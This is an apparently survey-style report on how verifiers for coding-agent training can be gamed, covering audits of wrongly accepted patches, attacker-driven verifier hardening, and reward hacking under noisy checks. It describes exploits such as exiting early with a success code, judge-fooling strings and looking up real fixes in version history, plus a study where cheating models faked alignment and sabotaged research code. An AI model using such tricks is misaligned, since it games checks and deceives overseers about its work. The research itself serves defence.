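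Rajan therefore compares each passing patch with the reference fix. A program first sets aside any patch whose changed lines match those of the reference fix. For the rest, a model writes a short script, called a probe, that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the ones the bug report mentions. The software runs the probe twice on the reference fix, drops any input whose result varies, and then runs the probe on the patch.

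A patch that corrects the order total in SWE-smith's shop only for orders of up to three items would pass both of the shop's tests. A probe with five items, a price of 10 and a delivery charge of 2 would return 60 with the reference fix but 20 with the patch, which still has the original bug for larger orders.

Two correct fixes can behave differently where a bug report leaves the behavior open, so a difference isn't always a mistake. Rajan therefore separately counts differences on inputs that the bug report mentions. A test on a dozen inputs can also miss a real difference, so a match doesn't prove that two patches are equivalent.

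### One set of tests, two attackers

Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two models. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacking model | Tasks with a passing patch | Patch differs from the reference fix | Differs on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
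| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference fix hidden | 24 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

On three of Sonnet 4's 14 tasks, only copies of the reference fix passed. The June version counted those tasks as faulty and reported a rate of 28.6%.

The tests were the same in every row, so these rates depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. Sonnet 5.5 beat 28 or 29 tasks in every run, and 35 different tasks over the three runs, so the gap between the two models isn't luck. A stronger model would probably beat more. The 57.8% depends on showing the attacker part of the reference fix, which a model in training wouldn't normally see. The sample is also small and comes from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

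Rajan also checked whether weak tests affect benchmark scores. Across 134 public submissions, models' solve rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could beat than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap exists because the comparison group includes tasks that hardly any model can pass, legitimately or not. Among tasks that the attacker could pass at all, the faulty ones still had modestly higher scores once Rajan pooled the three runs.

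### Wrong fixes in real training data

A deliberate attack shows what the tests permit. To see what they had actually rewarded, Rajan examined the 5,016 rollouts that SWE-smith used to train its model, all of which had passed the tests.

Rajan extracted 3,973 final patches, of which 280 matched the reference fix. From the others, Rajan took one per task in 12 projects and got a clear result for 873. Of these, 530 (60.7%) differed from the reference fix on some input, and 169 (19.4%) differed on an input that the bug report describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged that 60 were wrong fixes, 91 differed harmlessly, for example in ordering or formatting, and 18 were unclear.

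Rajan ran similar checks on two other public sets of rollouts, R2E-Gym's and Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. The latter uses tasks from SWE-rebench V2.

| Source of accepted rollouts | Patches compared | Differ on an input in the bug report | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | – | 9 (2.3%) |

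These percentages can't be compared with the attack rates, because a task can be easy to cheat on and still have produced only honest rollouts. The 57.8% is the share of tasks on which at least one of several deliberate attacks worked. The 19.4% is the share of ordinary accepted patches that disagree with the reference fix about something in the bug report, and the 6.9% is a model's estimate of how many of those patches are really wrong. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym figures leave out patches identical to the reference fix, so the share of wrong fixes among all accepted rollouts should be slightly lower. The Open-SWE-Traces figure comes from a stricter review, which may partly explain why it is lower.

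Models judged all of these rollouts. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed SWE-smith's 169 patches without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes but called another 32 wrong, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. Both reviewers are Claude models, so they may misread a bug report in the same way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment on small programming tasks, instead used rules that people had adjudicated, and found that 47.6% of rewarded false positives were genuinely wrong code. Rajan's 60 out of 169 is 36%, so in both audits a large share of the apparent errors were not confirmed.

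### Why two audits of DeepSWE disagree

The rule for deciding whether a difference from the reference solution is an error can matter more than the tests. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing solutions to five coding benchmarks and rejected 34.4% of them. A model looks for a requirement that a solution breaks, writes a test for it, and keeps the test only if the reference solution passes. A second model then checks that the task's instructions require the tested behavior.

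They rejected 7.6% of the passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified, but 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark whose tests people wrote by hand to avoid such gaps. Rajan also audited DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 patches (0.9%) as wrong.

The two audits had similar figures before Rajan applied stricter rules for calling a patch wrong. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) differed from the reference fix on a stated requirement, close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues rejected. Rajan then required two models to call a patch wrong, which left 47, and a stricter review cut these to 12. These rules lowered Rajan's figure from 40% to below 1%, but they may not explain the whole gap between the audits, which covered different models and patches. Some of the discarded cases may also be real errors, since the strict review marked 15 of the 47 as unsure.

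### Asking a model to repair the tests

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to catch wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified, then ran these tests on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. Adding those 65 to a verifier would have made it reject correct work. Six such tests from another run each had an obvious bug, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

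A test that accepts the reference fix can still be useless if it also accepts the wrong patch. Rajan first had a model judge read each test and predict whether it would reject the wrong patch. Of the judge's favorable verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. The test rejected the reference fix in 14 cases and accepted both patches in 16. Even after a program removed tests that rejected the reference fix, 16 of 42 verdicts (38%) were wrong.

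In the run with the cleanest comparison, the judge marked seven of eight faulty tasks as having working repairs, but execution confirmed only one. The June version of the paper relied on such verdicts for its count of nine repaired tasks out of 11.

A program can check each new test by running it on both patches, so no judge is needed. With that rule, Rajan's latest system produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's rollouts (the 60 above and 264 from a wider search). The 61.9% counts individual tests, while the 290 counts wrong fixes for which at least one test worked, so the two figures don't conflict. The later tests were probably also easier to write, since a probe had already found an input where the two patches disagreed.

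A working test shows only that the verifier now rejects one known wrong patch. The verifier might still miss other wrong patches, or reject correct ones written differently. Rajan ran new DeepSWE tests on 437 passing patches, and the tests rejected the 12 known to be wrong and another 19 that nobody has reviewed.

### Weaker models defending against stronger ones

Rajan repaired tests after finding wrong patches in old data. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gaps beforehand and asked whether a weaker model could protect a verifier against a stronger one.

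Their method, published in October, begins by separating the agent from the verifier. The agent works in one container, and the software copies only the expected output files into a second one for grading, so the agent can't tamper with the verifier directly. GPT-5.6-Luna, the weaker model, then reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, it proposes a repair to the verifier, the agent's container or the list of files to copy. A repair takes effect only if:

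- a review finds that it hasn't weakened the checks or changed the task
- every stored correct solution still passes
- a fresh solver, given only the instruction, can still complete the task

The next attack targets the repaired version, and the process continues for up to 15 rounds.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on 102 TerminalBench tasks and on 155 model-written command-line tasks from SETA. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent turned material such as Stack Overflow questions into containers, solutions and tests. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded when it attacked the tasks and when it tried to solve them honestly.

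| Tasks | Stage | Attacks, verifier's code hidden | Attacks, verifier's code visible | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| TerminalBench | After separation | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| TerminalBench | After repairs | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| SETA | Original | 90.1% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| SETA | After separation | 62.8% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| SETA | After repairs | 35.1% | 74.2% | 90.3% |

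The reductions are large, particularly when the attacker can't see the verifier's code, which is the usual situation in training. The other two attackers, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also succeeded much less often. Separation accounts for a good part of the improvement and doesn't require running any attacks.

With the repaired verifiers, the success rate of honest attempts fell by 1.9 points on TerminalBench and 5 points on SETA, and by 8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SETA. Some of the drop is probably correct work that the repaired verifiers reject. But nobody judged whether the honest attempts were correct, so some may also be wrong work that the original verifiers accepted.

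Without the three conditions on repairs, honest success on TerminalBench fell to 71.2%, while the success rate of attacks with the verifier's code visible fell only a little further, from 63.1% to 57.5%. One faulty repair to an image-classification task still accepted all 11 stored solutions. The fresh solver exposed the fault because its program needed a file that the repair no longer copied. In an earlier version of this work, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*) checked some repairs only against the reference solution, and those repairs blocked a legitimate technique that the reference didn't use.

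The repaired verifiers are still far from secure. Opus 5 made three attempts to cheat on each SETA task with the code hidden, and at least one succeeded on 50.3% of the tasks. A training run may make many more attempts, and it reinforces whatever earns the reward. An attempt also counted as a success only if GPT-5.6-Sol judged it a cheat, so the figures omit any attack it mistook for honest work. But hardening cost only about $1.65 per SETA task in recorded model fees, so repeating it with a stronger attacker would be affordable.

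### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

In SETA, as in General Agent, one agent writes both the solution and the tests, so the basic checks can miss an assumption built into both, such as a convention missing from the instruction. Shen and colleagues therefore had a second model examine tasks that every rollout had failed, and discarded 94 of them, about 2%, as badly designed. Like Microsoft's repairs, this review finds false negatives but not lenient tests.

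Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's earlier mistakes affect its tests. They used faulty programs that five models had written, excluding programs with easily detected faults. When a model wrote tests in the same conversation as its faulty program, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When the model saw only the task description in a fresh conversation, its tests caught 25%. The gap appeared for all five models, and asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove it.

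A generator should write the verifier from the instruction, either before writing the solution or in a separate conversation. This takes little extra work, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those misses may come from misunderstandings that the model repeats in any conversation, and others from testing too few inputs.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers that GPT-6 Astra had written. Eight had passed the model's own tests only because the tests shared the verifier's mistaken assumption and used solutions that it allowed. The model submitted the other eight even though none had accepted a complete correct solution in its tests.

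Adding a model judge doesn't necessarily add an independent check. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, judges tend to be too lenient. In one test on mathematics problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some scoring models are too strict instead, so a developer has to measure each model's errors.

Rajan tested the verifiers for 40 scientific tasks with a method that needs no model. A program corrupted the reference solution's output in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and checked whether the verifier still accepted it. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong results, and Rajan's single-attempt attacks had failed against all five. The method tests only the kinds of corruption that somebody thought to include, but that list doesn't depend on what the task's author overlooked.

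### Faults from people and faults from generators

Much of what Rajan measured comes from human-written tests, including those SWE-smith takes from existing projects. Careful human work doesn't remove the problem. After the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, Rajan found faulty tests in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Human-written tests also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this fault in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

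The generator also introduces faults. In 15 of SWE-smith's harmless cases, the trained model's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did. A model had written these reports, and they didn't quite match the code they described. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of tasks in unchecked model-written web environments had a working solution within the step limit.

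Verifiers written by models also seem to err more often by rejecting valid solutions than by accepting invalid ones. Across VerifierBench, the 19 models' verifiers rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Yin and colleagues used human-made verifiers as the answer key, after discarding 45 of 267 tasks because the original materials were faulty, 35 of them due to one error in how TerminalBench read test results. The benchmark therefore measures how far models fall short of screened verifiers, and it doesn't show whether they do worse than the unscreened ones people usually write.

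*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing human-written and generated tasks, although it wasn't designed to. The same three models attacked command-line tasks of both kinds, succeeding on 14 of the 89 human-written tasks in TerminalBench 2.0 (15.7%) and 241 of the 1,376 generated tasks in SETA (17.5%). With only 89 tasks in the first group, a difference this small means very little. The two collections also differ in subject and difficulty, so even equal rates wouldn't show that their verifiers were equally good.

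Three papers report the same total of 3,632 successful attacks but disagree on the number of faulty tasks in TerminalBench 2.0. Bercovich and colleagues count 14, Zhong and colleagues count 13, and Zeng and colleagues count 47. Their counts for SETA are almost identical. With the count of 47, the human-written tasks look three times as vulnerable as the generated ones.

None of these studies compares human-written and model-written verifiers under equal conditions. Such a comparison would have people and models write verifiers for the same tasks in the same environments, then test both sets with the same attacks and the same varied correct solutions.

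## Training on leaky tests: when faulty checks change what a model learns

The audits found that faulty tests are common, whoever writes them. Their effect on a model in training depends partly on how hard the tasks are, because when few attempts are correct, even a verifier that seldom errs can give most of its reward to wrong work.

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong work with probability a and rejects correct work with probability b. If the true solve rate is p, a share p(1 − b) of all rollouts is correct and rewarded, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and rewarded. The observed solve rate is the sum of the two:

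a + (1 − a − b)p.

The table uses illustrative values of 5% for a and 10% for b.

| True solve rate | Observed solve rate | Share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 26.3% | 14% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 51% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 0% | 5% | 100% |

The last row shows a problem with filtering tasks by solve rate. With this verifier, an impossible task has about a 96% chance of being marked as solved at least once in 64 attempts, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered one success enough to keep a task.

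### Random errors and repeatable ones

Training can still go in the right direction when about half the reward goes to wrong work. If the true solve rate is 5%, and correct rollouts earn 0.9 on average while wrong ones earn 0.05, the mean reward is 0.0925. The average advantage is then about +0.81 for a correct rollout and −0.04 for a wrong one. Some wrong rollouts still earn high rewards, but over many attempts the updates favor correct work.

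This argument assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong rollout. Suppose instead that it always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 5% of the wrong rollouts, and rejects all the others. The error rate is the same as before, but this kind of answer now has an advantage of +0.91, higher than that of correct work, so training will make it more common.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed the random case mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on J, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. In the example above, J is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. If J is positive, training eliminates wrong answers. If it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial noise,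 its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

Their model also gives the speed of learning. With GRPO, the share of correct answers grows at a rate proportional to

J × p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. For the example verifier, this works out at 84% of the speed with a perfect verifier when p is 25%, 64% when p is 5%, and 36% when p is 1%. Random errors therefore cost the most time on the hardest tasks.

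Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a model can tolerate quite a lot of this noise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and reversed every test result in some groups of rollouts. Reversing the results in up to 20% of groups lowered the validation score by less than one point, and 30% lowered it by about two points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, so a loss of almost three points at 20% is still plausible. At 40%, the score fell substantially.

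Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so no wrong program could earn a reward reliably. Real judges make more consistent mistakes. When a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the test results, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.871. These were single runs, and the judges differed in both how often and how consistently they erred.

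*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of error more cleanly by adding known faults to a verifier for decimal arithmetic. Random errors and repeatable false negatives mainly delayed learning. In one extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Repeatable false positives did more damage. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with that word and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped rising too early because it got full reward whether or not its answer was correct. In another run, the verifier accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

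Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given to all outputs containing the word. If the word is common and this average is negative, rewarding the word teaches the model to do worse. If the average is positive, accuracy usually just levels off.

The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much damage it did. One faulty verifier accepted near misses on either side of the right answer. Accepting them on only one side lowered the error rate but led to worse results, especially for the larger model. Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent the early plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

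### A preregistered test of ordinary leaks

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, an experiment from July 2026, studied gaps already present in MBPP's own tests rather than deliberately planted faults. It was preregistered, meaning that the main analysis was fixed before the data existed.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, five times with each of two verifiers. One verifier ran MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other ran a different set of about 105 generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same. The larger type of test suite then graded both versions of the model on 292 problems not used in training.

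Training on the stronger tests gave a score only 0.20 points higher than training on the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Under the plan, the original tests were acceptable if using them lowered the score by no more than 1.5 points, and the whole interval is well within that limit.

The original tests passed despite being leaky. About 15% of the rollouts they rewarded failed the stronger tests. A check made before training had predicted which problems this would affect. It sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. On the problems it flagged, 46% of rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

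The effect was probably small because training didn't teach the model anything new about the gaps. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and the share of rewarded rollouts that were false positives stayed flat. On the problem with the largest persistent leak, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different, so there was no single trick to reinforce. Each gap was also specific to one problem. Forgetting about empty lists might earn a reward on one problem but wouldn't help on the next if its tests included an empty list.

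The result rules out a large average loss in this setting, but it is weaker evidence than the 0.20-point figure makes it seem. Both versions gained only about two points from training, so a loss of 0.75 points, roughly the upper limit, would be more than a third of that gain. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the problems were short. A follow-up ran two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in rewarded mistakes, but it had enough data to detect moderate growth in only one of them.

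### Shortcuts that work on every task

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, April 2026), a model learned to exploit the verifier for logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and marks some as eastbound, and the model must find the rule, which might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier only checked whether the answer labelled the listed trains correctly, so an answer that named the eastbound trains without giving a rule would pass.

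Helff and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps with this verifier. In a second run, the verifier applied each answer to the same puzzle with the trains renamed. A real rule still works after the renaming, but an answer that just lists the old names fails.

In the first run, the model's reward and its score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the divergence is large and has an obvious cause. The fix is also easy because a program can rename the trains, so nobody has to think of new test cases.

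Model judges can fail in a similar way. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of tasks in imitation phone apps. Its verifier uses a program to check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model to judge free text. During reinforcement learning with this verifier, an agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complicated code. The judge accepted one message in which the agent claimed to have counted the user's calendar events, even though the message consisted mostly of nested "if" statements and named no contact.

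This happened on search tasks, where the final message is the only thing to grade. Froger and colleagues added a general check on the style of messages and saw no further exploitation in follow-up experiments. They also tested their verifier on 450 hand-labelled attempts, and 99% of those it accepted were correct. However, the attempts came from agents that hadn't trained against the verifier, so this kind of test can miss faults that only an agent under training would find.

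### Predicting which fault a model will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* whether a developer could predict before training which exploit a model would learn. Some judges of mathematics answers accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. A model can only learn to use such a string if it sometimes writes it by chance, so the judge's error rate isn't enough to predict whether the model will.

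Their prediction, which they call exposure, is the rate at which the model writes a string, times the rate at which the judge accepts it, times the number of rollouts per step, which was 256. A string that the model writes in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A string that the model writes in 0.3% of its answers and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7. Training should therefore favor the first string, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

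In 12 of the 36 main runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the judge. The string with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's error rate alone would have predicted the right string in six of them, and the model's habits alone in two. A judge with 97.9% accuracy on a standard test was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one of three, so the more accurate judge was the worse choice here.

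Patching one fault delayed the exploitation only briefly. In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the string the model had exploited before, and the model began exploiting a different string only 10 to 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

The main limitation is that they had to plant the strings in the model's earlier training examples. Without this, the model wrote a string of one of the 14 known types in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, and it never learned to exploit the judge in 300 steps. The method also needs a list of candidate faults, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. Still, sampling the starting model takes little compute, and it also worked in the July experiment, where samples from the untrained model showed which problems would leak.

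### What stronger tests add

Training on stronger tests seems to help more for repairs to real software than it did on MBPP. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE that had passed the basic checks. On 5,351 of them (30%), a model given only the bug report could write a plausible but wrong patch that received full reward.

They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks. The reference fix still had to pass, and every new check had to follow from the bug report or the software's established behavior. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

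The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. The untrained model had scored about 47%, so the gain with the original tests was roughly a third smaller. Training with the stronger tests gave higher scores at every checkpoint that Liu and colleagues compared, but most of their comparisons used a single run per condition, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

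Their training setup may have made weak tests more harmful. It stopped using a task once all eight rollouts in a group passed. By step 250, it had dropped 41% of tasks when training with the original tests, but only 29% with the stronger ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to false successes. If they are right, the setup dropped some tasks before the model had learned to solve them. Part of the difference could come from stronger tests rejecting correct fixes, though the higher benchmark score suggests this wasn't a serious problem.

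### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

A model that learns to cheat may also change in ways unrelated to the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through either specially written documents or a prompt, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments that they chose because cheating was possible. One trick was to end the program early with an exit code that signals success, so the tests never ran.

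The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned, and tried to sabotage research code when working as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

Three measures worked: preventing the cheating itself, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third measure, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior mostly disappeared.

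The success of inoculation suggests that the harm came from the model learning to do something it understood to be forbidden, rather than from the wrong code itself. If so, the unintentional mistakes that passed MBPP's tests should be much less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* draws the same distinction but doesn't test it. The Anthropic experiment also made it easier than usual for the model to discover how to cheat, so it shows what can happen once a model cheats, but not how often ordinary training leads to cheating.

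### Why the results differ

The most useful distinction between these experiments is whether one trick works on many tasks. A list of train names passes every puzzle, and a confusing message might pass any search task with the same judge. Each success makes the model more likely to use the trick on the next task, so the trick can spread quickly. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from problem to problem, so a model gets only a few chances to learn each one. Artificial random noise has no pattern for a model to learn.

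*Arctic-SWE* doesn't fully fit this pattern, because its gaps also belonged to individual tasks but seem to have lowered the score by several points. One reason is that every task in that comparison had a known gap, whereas the check before training flagged only 77 of the 250 MBPP problems. The model also had far more to gain from training. The loss was a third of that gain, which is close to the upper limit in the MBPP experiment, so the two results may not conflict.

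Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. GRPO helps explain this because it gives an exploit more credit when few honest attempts succeed. When it divides by the standard deviation, a rewarded rollout has an advantage of about √((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of rollouts that the judge accepts. The advantage is 2.0 if the judge accepts 20%, which was typical of their hard problems, and 0.75 if it accepts 64%, as on the easy ones.

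The same pattern appears in finished models. Helff and colleagues gave several models 1,000 puzzles about trains and found 458 shortcuts in the harder half, compared with 40 in the easier half. Models without this kind of reinforcement learning, such as GPT-4o, took none. Olmo-3-32B also took none, but Olmo-3.1-32B, which underwent reinforcement learning for longer, took 13. This hints that a short experiment can end before a shortcut appears.

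Greater ability can make a model use shortcuts less or more often. GPT-5 used a shortcut on only 4 of the 1,000 puzzles, while the much weaker GPT-5-nano used one on 368, presumably because GPT-5 could solve more of them properly. But when GPT-5-mini had more time to reason, its shortcuts rose from none to 32 and then to more than 80. A capable model is also better at finding faults that take some searching. In 60 software repair trials by Liu and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model used forbidden information in 19, mostly by finding the real fix in the project's version history. When they removed the later history and blocked network access, the model never used forbidden information. The risk is probably greatest when a model is capable enough to find a shortcut but can't yet do the task without one.

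Generated environments are likely to meet these conditions fairly often. Developers want tasks near the limit of what the solver can do, where few legitimate attempts succeed. One generator may also write thousands of verifiers, and if it tends to omit the same check, the same trick will work in all of them. A missing check for unwanted extra bookings is a small gap in one spa's application, but a solver could learn to rely on it if a thousand applications share it. No experiment has yet compared faults repeated across a generator's environments with the more scattered faults in human-written tests.

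## What automation does to the cost and number of environments

Searching for faults that a generator repeats takes rollouts, model fees and people's time. Developers mostly leave the cost of this search out of the prices they publish for generated environments. This is one reason those prices look so low compared with the prices of hand-built environments, and the other is that the two sets of prices cover different things.

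### What each price buys

According to Barber and Denain, a hand-built task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a very complex software task can cost $20,000. They price the application separately, at about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a faithful imitation of a product like Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. If each is used for 200 tasks, the website copy adds $100 to the price of a task and the Slack imitation adds $1,500.

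Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClawEnvKit* that they generated 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. Each environment is really a task with an instruction, starting data, a list of tools and scoring rules, and all of them run on the same 15 imitation services, such as email. The services are based on those in Claw-Eval, a human-written benchmark, so the $80 probably doesn't include building them. A single model call judges whether each task is possible, which is a weaker check than running a reference solution.

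Li and colleagues estimate that automated generation costs 13,800 times less than human work. That implies a hand-written task costs about $1,060, or $530 an hour at their estimate of two hours per task. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, a company that sells tasks made by experts, gives $150 an hour as an example of expert pay. At that rate the ratio would still be about 3,900.

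In *AUTOENV*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) spent an average of $4.12 on each of 100 attempts to generate an entire environment, a small text-based game with its own rules and a program that makes new levels. The 36 games in the final collection average 471 lines of code. Only 65 of the attempts passed every check, so each usable environment cost an average of $6.34. When a person reviewed the theme first, 80% passed instead of 60%, and the cost per usable environment fell from $7.22 to $4.35, not counting the reviewer's time.

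The website copies in VeriEnv, which Chae and colleagues' coding agent made from screenshots, are the closest match to hand-built applications. One copy costs $3.60, including about 50 tasks. A $20,000 hand-built replica costs over 5,000 times as much. But about a quarter of the VeriEnv verifiers that people checked were faulty.

| Unit | Price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built task | $200–$2,000 | A goal and a verifier |
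| Hand-built application | $20,000–$300,000 | Working software for hundreds of tasks |
| ClawEnvKit environment | $0.08 | One task on shared imitation services |
| AutoEnv environment | $4.12 | One attempt at making a small text game |
| VeriEnv website | $3.60 | A simple copy of a website and about 50 tasks |

The figures for hand-built environments are also market prices, which include the vendor's profit, and an exclusive sale costs four or five times as much as a shared one. The figures for generated environments are mostly model fees and leave out the salaries of the researchers who designed the system. The real gap is therefore smaller than the gap in the table, though only a very large correction would close it.

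### OpenSWE: $20 a task or $163

In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report spending $891,000, or roughly $20 per task, to build OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 Python repair tasks based on GitHub pull requests. For each pull request, agents studied the project, wrote its installation file and wrote a script to run the relevant tests. The script had to pass the no-op and reference-solution checks, and another agent read the logs for shortcuts such as a hard-coded result. A cluster of 64 machines processed about 572,000 pull requests in two weeks.

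Fu and colleagues then spent another $576,000 on rollouts and selection. They had GLM-4.7 attempt each task four times and kept the roughly 9,000 tasks that it solved once or twice. The total cost of $1.47 million comes to about $163 per remaining task.

Besides a better environment, the $163 bought about 13,000 successful rollouts, which Fu and colleagues used to train their models by imitation. Many of the rejected tasks may have worked properly but been too easy or too hard for GLM-4.7. A company training a stronger model would want a different selection and have to pay for the sampling again.

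Four attempts also give only a crude estimate of difficulty. If a task's true solve rate is p, its chance of being solved exactly once or twice is

4p(1 − p)³ + 6p²(1 − p)².

A task with a solve rate of 40% has a 69% chance of being kept, but one with a solve rate of 5% has only a 19% chance, so most of the hardest solvable tasks are lost. Running more attempts would keep some of them but would cost more.

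### Compute and checking

Even $163 can be small compared with the cost of training on a task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued that a fixed budget forces a choice between a few carefully made tasks and many generated ones that are less varied and give weaker rewards. They wrote for Mechanize, which builds environments and would benefit if customers paid more for each one. Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, based on $7.50 per rollout, 64 rollouts per pass and five passes.

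Other estimates are lower. Redwood Research's September 2025 essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* gives a guess of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. Foody describes a training run with 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of compute, or about $278 of compute per task.

People's time is the other large expense, and hand-built tasks need checking too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, although people wrote the instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. In its final round of audits, models compared instructions with tests and looked for reasonable solutions that the tests had rejected. They flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags. Whenever an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who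 had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve the task from the new text.

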